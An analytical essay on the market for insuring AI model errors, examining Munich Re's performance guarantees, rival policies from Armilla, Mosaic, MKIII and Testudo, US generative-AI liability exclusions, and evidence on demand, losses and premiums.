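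Munich Re's own research gives reasons to take this seriously. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained eight models to predict California house prices and removed a different piece of information from each. The models' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated, because most of the models relied on location and income. In another experiment, they adapted several foundation models to different tasks. Those that did well at judging the sentiment of financial news also tended to do well at recognizing emotions in Twitter messages, but the link was weaker for sorting news articles by topic.

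An insurer could not simply put these correlations into the formula above. The experiment with foundation models shows that a better model improves several applications, but it does not measure how often those applications would fail together after an update. The datasets were also small. Li and colleagues call the work a starting point and say they have not yet derived theoretical limits on the correlations.

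The simplest protection is to limit the total amount insured on any one foundation model. If each policy pays at most $1 million and an insurer sells no more than 30 policies for applications built on the same model, a failure of that model can cost it at most $30 million. Von Gablenz told Munich Re that the company uses its research in such accumulation controls, but he did not say what the limits were. A cap limits how much insurance is available to companies that want to use the most popular model.

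### The question about AI agents

A member of the Canadian audience asked how Munich Re approaches AI agents. Berger replied that AI with a real-world impact "comes with real-world risk." He said that companies have to let AI make decisions to get the full benefits of automation, and that those decisions can have consequences for the policyholder.

This explains why companies might want insurance for agents, but it is little help in pricing it. A fraud model makes one decision about each order, and someone can later check it. An agent might read an email, look up an account, change a delivery address and issue a refund. If a task takes 20 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 18%. Some of those errors would be harmless, while others could empty the account. Munich Re prefers a single task and restricted inputs, which is hard to reconcile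 with an agent whose main advantage is doing many things.

### Pricing before claims exist

Berger said insurers can price AI risks without waiting for claims. Developers already train a model on one set of data and test it on another. He told the conference that if this testing is statistically sound, Munich Re can estimate the distribution of the model's errors and use it to set a price.

He is right that waiting has serious disadvantages. *Mind the Gap* counted 137 AI-related lawsuits in a public database by February 2024, going back to 2004. Most had not concluded, so an insurer could learn very little from them about the cost of a typical case. But a test can produce thousands of observations before anyone buys a policy. If a model gets 500 of 10,000 representative test cases wrong, its true error rate is very probably between 4.6% and 5.4%.

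But that range is only valid while the model's work resembles the test. Berger's drift claim shows what happens when it doesn't. Suppose fraudsters used to send stolen goods to unfamiliar addresses, then learned to send them to the cardholder's address and steal them from the doorstep. An order that looked safe in the test may now be fraudulent. Testing the model on ten million old orders instead of 10,000 would give a more precise estimate of its old error rate, but wouldn't help estimate the new one.

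Claims data have this weakness too, since a car insurer also assumes that next year will resemble earlier ones, but decades of claims include some bad years. Munich Re most needs to know the chance of serious drift, which tests are least able to measure. An AI company might have only 36 months of test results, and even if they show no serious drift, they cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance as high as 8% a month.

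Berger can reasonably reply that Munich Re monitors performance and limits the guarantee to an agreed use, so it does not have to trust the original test forever. Monitoring can reveal a problem quickly when the correct answers are known soon after the model's decisions. If a model makes 10,000 decisions a month and its error rate jumps from 5% to 9%, a week of checked decisions is enough to make the change unmistakable. In fraud detection, however, a shop may not learn about a fraudulent order until the cardholder disputes the charge weeks later, and somebody then has to retrain the model. Limits on use prevent a model tested on shoe orders from being used on plane tickets, but they don't help if the orders are still for shoes and fraudsters change their methods.

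The statistical bounds that Berger developed with Singh and colleagues help with a change in the mix of cases, such as a shift toward more expensive orders, but not with the kind of drift he described to Risk & Insurance. An insurer would also have to estimate how the mix had changed, which Berger and his colleagues knew exactly in their experiments. The researchers leave other changes to future work and mention finance as a field where customers' behaviour can shift abruptly.

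Insurers also cannot predict court awards from test data, so the data are a better basis for a guarantee on machine diagnostics than for cover against lawsuits. The client usually runs the tests and knows more about their flaws than the insurer does. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry research body, lists this imbalance of information and the size of the possible losses among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI.

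Munich Re can still sell the insurance by adding a margin for drift and limiting what it pays. The right margin depends on how often insured models have drifted badly enough to cause a claim. By 2024, Munich Re had been selling these policies for more than five years and had some evidence on that, but Berger gave his interviewers only the two examples.

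## Berger's growth predictions and the competing products

In December 2023 Berger told S&P Global Market Intelligence that insurers still had to decide how to cover the risks of generative AI. They could include the risks in ordinary policies as standard, add them through amendments that cost extra, or sell separate policies. He called these options "three buckets" and expected the industry to become clearer about them. He didn't say which bucket would become the largest, or when.

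Gregory Eskins, who led cyber products at the insurance broker Marsh, argued in the same article that existing policies could still work. He thought insurers should ask clients more questions and charge for any added risk before rushing into new products or excluding AI entirely. George Beattie of the insurer CFC expected AI to need its own branch of insurance in five to ten years, once it could perform adaptive, human-level tasks. Within 18 months, insurers at Lloyd's of London were backing a separate AI policy.

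Berger was more enthusiastic when he spoke to Insurance Business in 2024. He said demand would "continue to grow enormously" and that Munich Re was one of the few insurers with a dedicated AI product. Munich Re offered limits, the most a policy will pay, of 5 million to 50 million euros per AI model. He gave no market size or date for this forecast either, or for the growth he told Computer Weekly he saw in covering legal risks. A very small market could grow tenfold and still be small. Berger was also predicting growth for something he sold, as von Gablenz later did.

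### What the rival policies pay for

Berger told Insurance Business that other companies were looking into the area and would know Munich Re's first products, but he didn't name or assess any of those companies. Several competing products are now on sale, and they differ in what triggers a payout.

| Cover | What triggers payment | Whose loss it pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, aiSure | Error rate above an agreed threshold, or each error | AI company's guarantee payments; AI user's own loss; some lawsuits | €5 million to €50 million per model (2024) |
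| Armilla, at Lloyd's (May 2025) | Lawsuit over an AI tool that has fallen below its initial performance | Policyholder's damages and legal fees | Not stated |
| MKIII mortgage screening | More defaults than predicted, because of the model's errors | Mortgage lenders | Tens of millions of dollars for all lenders together |
| Mosaic with Munich Re (February 2026) | Model misses an agreed accuracy target | AI company's guarantee payments | €15 million |
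| Testudo (by February 2026) | Liability for harm caused by generative AI | Company that uses the AI | Not stated |

Armilla is a start-up that tests AI models and arranges insurance for them. According to Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times article, its policy could pay if a chatbot gave correct information 95% of the time at first but only 85% later. The policy would not cover errors by a chatbot that was right 85% of the time from the beginning, because its performance had not declined. Chaucer, one of the Lloyd's insurers behind the policy, said it would refuse systems that were too prone to breakdown. Armilla also avoids medical diagnostics and mental health applications, according to Urbain, in *Who covers AI business blunders?*.

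A broker at Lockton, which sells Armilla's policy, explained why a company that already has errors and omissions insurance might also want it. A general policy with a $5 million limit might pay no more than $25,000 for AI losses. Under such a policy, a company that lost $1 million through its chatbot would recover 2.5% of its loss, even though the policy expressly covers AI.

Mosaic's policy is much closer to Berger's original product. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, says the company could insure, for example, a guarantee that a property valuation will be within 10% of the sale price or that a fraud model will catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic needs past data comparing the model's predictions with what happened to judge whether the guarantee is realistic.

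Three months before the launch, Bertram called AI outputs "too much of a black box," according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*, and Mosaic was declining to insure large language models. Berger had already argued that Munich Re's method works for black-box models. But the three examples Bertram gave the newspaper all involve a sale price, a defect or a fraud that somebody can check later. Mixides reports that the joint policy also covers hallucinations, for which the correct answer is often harder to establish.

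MKIII, a start-up with 11 employees, uses AI to screen mortgage borrowers for small US lenders. Lucas reports that its insurance covers "excess errors" by the model but not defaults caused by interest rates, a recession or new regulation. Suppose the model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, and 5% do. If a recession has raised defaults among similar borrowers elsewhere from 2% to 4%, then two of the three extra percentage points probably come from the economy and one from the model. The lender and the insurer have opposite interests in this calculation. Berger prefers cover that pays whatever the reason for the errors, which avoids the dispute, but few insurers would want to cover a recession unintentionally. Munich Re has agreed to cover the model's errors, and Armilla evaluated the software and helped to obtain cover from other reinsurers.

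MKIII's lenders paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover. If $3 million bought $30 million of cover, for example, the reinsurers would lose money if they had to pay the full amount more than once every ten years. The protection is expensive, but MKIII's co-founder said its main value was "capital relief." A lender has to hold some of its own money against possible losses, and insurance lets it hold less and lend more. This is a more concrete reason to buy insurance than the trust Berger spoke of in his early interviews, but it applies only to businesses with such capital requirements.

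Testudo, another start-up with backing from Lloyd's, starts from lawsuits instead of error rates, scanning US court data to see where generative AI creates liability. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour from general facts such as which company's model the client uses and what for. Munich Re gets much better information about one model by examining a client's own tests, but Testudo has more information about lawsuits, and its data are accumulating quickly. Insurance Journal (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which the number of AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% from 2024 to 2025.

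### The Air Canada chatbot under each policy

Air Canada was the airline in the chatbot case that Berger discussed with Emerj, and a tribunal made it honour the discount its chatbot had invented. Armilla said its policy would have covered the airline's loss on the cheaper tickets if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. One false answer is not enough to show that it did. In a hypothetical example, the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month and got 5% of them wrong when Armilla first assessed it. If the error rate is still 5%, the false discount is one of about 500 errors expected that month, and Armilla pays nothing even though the airline lost its case. Armilla would pay if the error rate had risen to, say, 15%.

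A Munich Re policy with a threshold of 7% would also pay nothing at an error rate of 5%. At 15% it would pay an agreed amount for each of the 800 errors above the threshold, whether or not a passenger had made a claim, while Armilla would pay only when a passenger had made one. Munich Re could instead write a policy that pays for every error. That would cover the single false discount, but the premium would have to pay for the 500 errors expected each month.

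Testudo's liability cover seems to fit this case best, because the airline was held responsible for what its chatbot told a passenger. But one passenger's discount would probably be smaller than the deductible, the part of a loss the policyholder pays. All of these policies would be more useful to an airline whose chatbot had misled thousands of passengers.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Berger's three buckets left out risks that insurers refuse to cover. That was reasonable in December 2023, because the industry had not yet imposed any exclusions for generative AI. But in November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. Berkley wanted to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

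In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, as the law firm Fenwick describes. The broadest one removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," which includes defamation. A narrower version removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, but ISO wordings underlie roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

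Regulators have rarely objected. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that states approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filling Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, an association of US insurance agents, gives a lower approval rate of just over 41% for AI exclusions filed between January and 21 April 2026. But regulators had rejected fewer than 1%, so most of the rest were probably still pending. Rejections were often for wording that was too broad or did not define generative AI properly.

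It is much less clear how many policies now contain an exclusion. An insurer may get the wording approved and keep it for possible later use, as AIG said it would. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the exclusions, but he told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer in the same article expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hold back because customers who use AI everywhere would find such policies less attractive.

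In September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it, and that most companies had not bought a separate AI policy. Her company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks.

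Exclusions could help Berger's prediction come true, and Munich Re expects them to, based on the history of cyber cover. They would add less demand for the performance guarantees his team developed, because those guarantees can't properly replace injury cover, or fire cover on the chemical plant. A shop whose chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice needs liability insurance, so the exclusions create more demand for policies like Testudo's, or for the liability cover Munich Re has since added.

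The generative AI exclusions may also cover other kinds of AI. ISO defines generative AI as a system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses." An insurer could argue that a fraud model's score is a response, although few people would call such a model generative. Courts have not yet settled how broadly to read these clauses.

### How much companies want the cover

Most of the evidence that businesses want AI insurance comes from what they say rather than what they buy. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, surveyed 600 companies for the Geneva Association, 100 in each of the six largest insurance markets. More than 90% wanted insurance for the risks of generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. A company that spends $200,000 a year on insurance would then pay at least another $20,000.

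Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. Everyone in the survey already used generative AI and had bought or renewed business insurance within three years, so the 90% does not describe companies in general. Respondents also did not have to commit to buying anything. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large companies believed that their current policies already covered these risks. Such companies have little reason to buy a new policy until they discover that they are wrong, perhaps when an insurer adds an exclusion or refuses a claim.

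The companies also wanted something different from what Berger mainly described. Their top concern was cybersecurity, which he had said belongs under cyber insurance. They most wanted AI cover to be included in cyber policies, although over 40% saw a place for separate AI insurance. In an additional analysis, severe failures increased demand, but frequent minor ones did not necessarily do so. This is a problem for a product that Munich Re describes as suited to frequent, small errors, because a business that loses $50 on each of 500 errors a month may treat the $25,000 as a running cost.

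Companies that had suffered severe AI failures were especially keen on insurance. Their demand helps sales, but it is bad for an insurer that can't tell which of them have fixed the problem. Munich Re's testing requirements are a sensible defence, though they also exclude some of the customers who want cover most.

Jia and colleagues also assessed whether insurers can supply what these companies want. They consider traditional AI relatively insurable because it performs narrow tasks and its errors are easier to predict and measure. They rate generative AI much less insurable because its open-ended output may be false, biased or infringing in ways nobody listed beforehand. They acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. Munich Re partly addresses the problem of open-ended output by insisting on one narrow task, but Berger predicted in 2024 that enormous growth would come with the spread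 of generative AI in general.

### Losses and premiums so far

Companies would have a stronger reason to buy AI insurance if AI were already causing large insured losses. Allianz Commercial, the German insurer's business for corporate clients, published a report on AI claims in November 2026. Its press release, reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), puts AI outside the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Allianz was tracking claims worth millions of euros, including accidents allegedly caused by defective AI safety systems in vehicles and shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI. It thought such cases could cost the industry around $100 million.

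Managers worry about AI far more than these losses suggest. They ranked it second in Allianz's 2026 survey of business risks, up from tenth a year earlier. Allianz argues that the recorded losses understate the danger because insurers often can't prove that AI contributed to a fraud, a cyberattack or a bad decision. This "grey area," as Allianz's *AI Risk* calls it, surely exists, but nobody knows its size, and Allianz has an interest in emphasizing it because it sells insurance. Shareholder lawsuits are firmer evidence of a rising trend. Investors filed 7 AI-related class actions in the United States in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in 2026 by August.

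These lawsuits are a poor test of Berger's own market because they normally fall under directors and officers insurance, which protects a company's leaders against claims over their decisions. A payment under a fraud model's performance guarantee might never appear in another insurer's figures. Bertram said there is claims experience for the type of cover Munich Re has sold since 2018, but he gave no number.

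Figures for premiums are just as patchy. PYMNTS reports that separate AI policies from Munich Re and several start-ups have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, but it doesn't give the number of policies sold. The number of sellers has clearly grown since Berger called Munich Re one of the few, and he was right that more insurers wanted to take part. But a market with many new sellers can still be small. In September 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) still proposed government measures to help the United States develop a robust market.

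Von Gablenz made the boldest forecast. According to Urbain, he estimated that AI insurance could become larger than cyber insurance. Munich Re put the global cyber insurance market at $15 billion in May 2026, according to *Cyber re/insurance market hits new high as AI risks reshape coverage* (Araullo, 2026). Deloitte has projected that AI premiums could reach as much as $4.8 billion a year by 2032, less than a third of what companies already pay for cyber cover. At an average premium of $100,000, AI insurers would need 48,000 policies to reach Deloitte's figure and 150,000 to match today's cyber market.

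Urbain reports no date for von Gablenz's estimate, so it may still turn out to be right. Even established kinds of insurance are difficult to forecast. In *Cyber Risks*, Munich Re expected the cyber insurance market to reach $16.3 billion in 2025, but the following May it reported a figure of $15 billion.

Premiums can also grow because losses push up prices, as happened in cyber insurance. Deloitte notes that cyberattacks in the United States doubled between 2016 and 2019 and that the price of cover then rose substantially. If 1,000 companies each pay $50,000 for AI insurance and heavy losses double the price, the market grows from $50 million to $100 million with no new customers. To test Berger's claim about demand, one would need to know how many companies buy the cover and how much of it they buy, and he gave neither figure.
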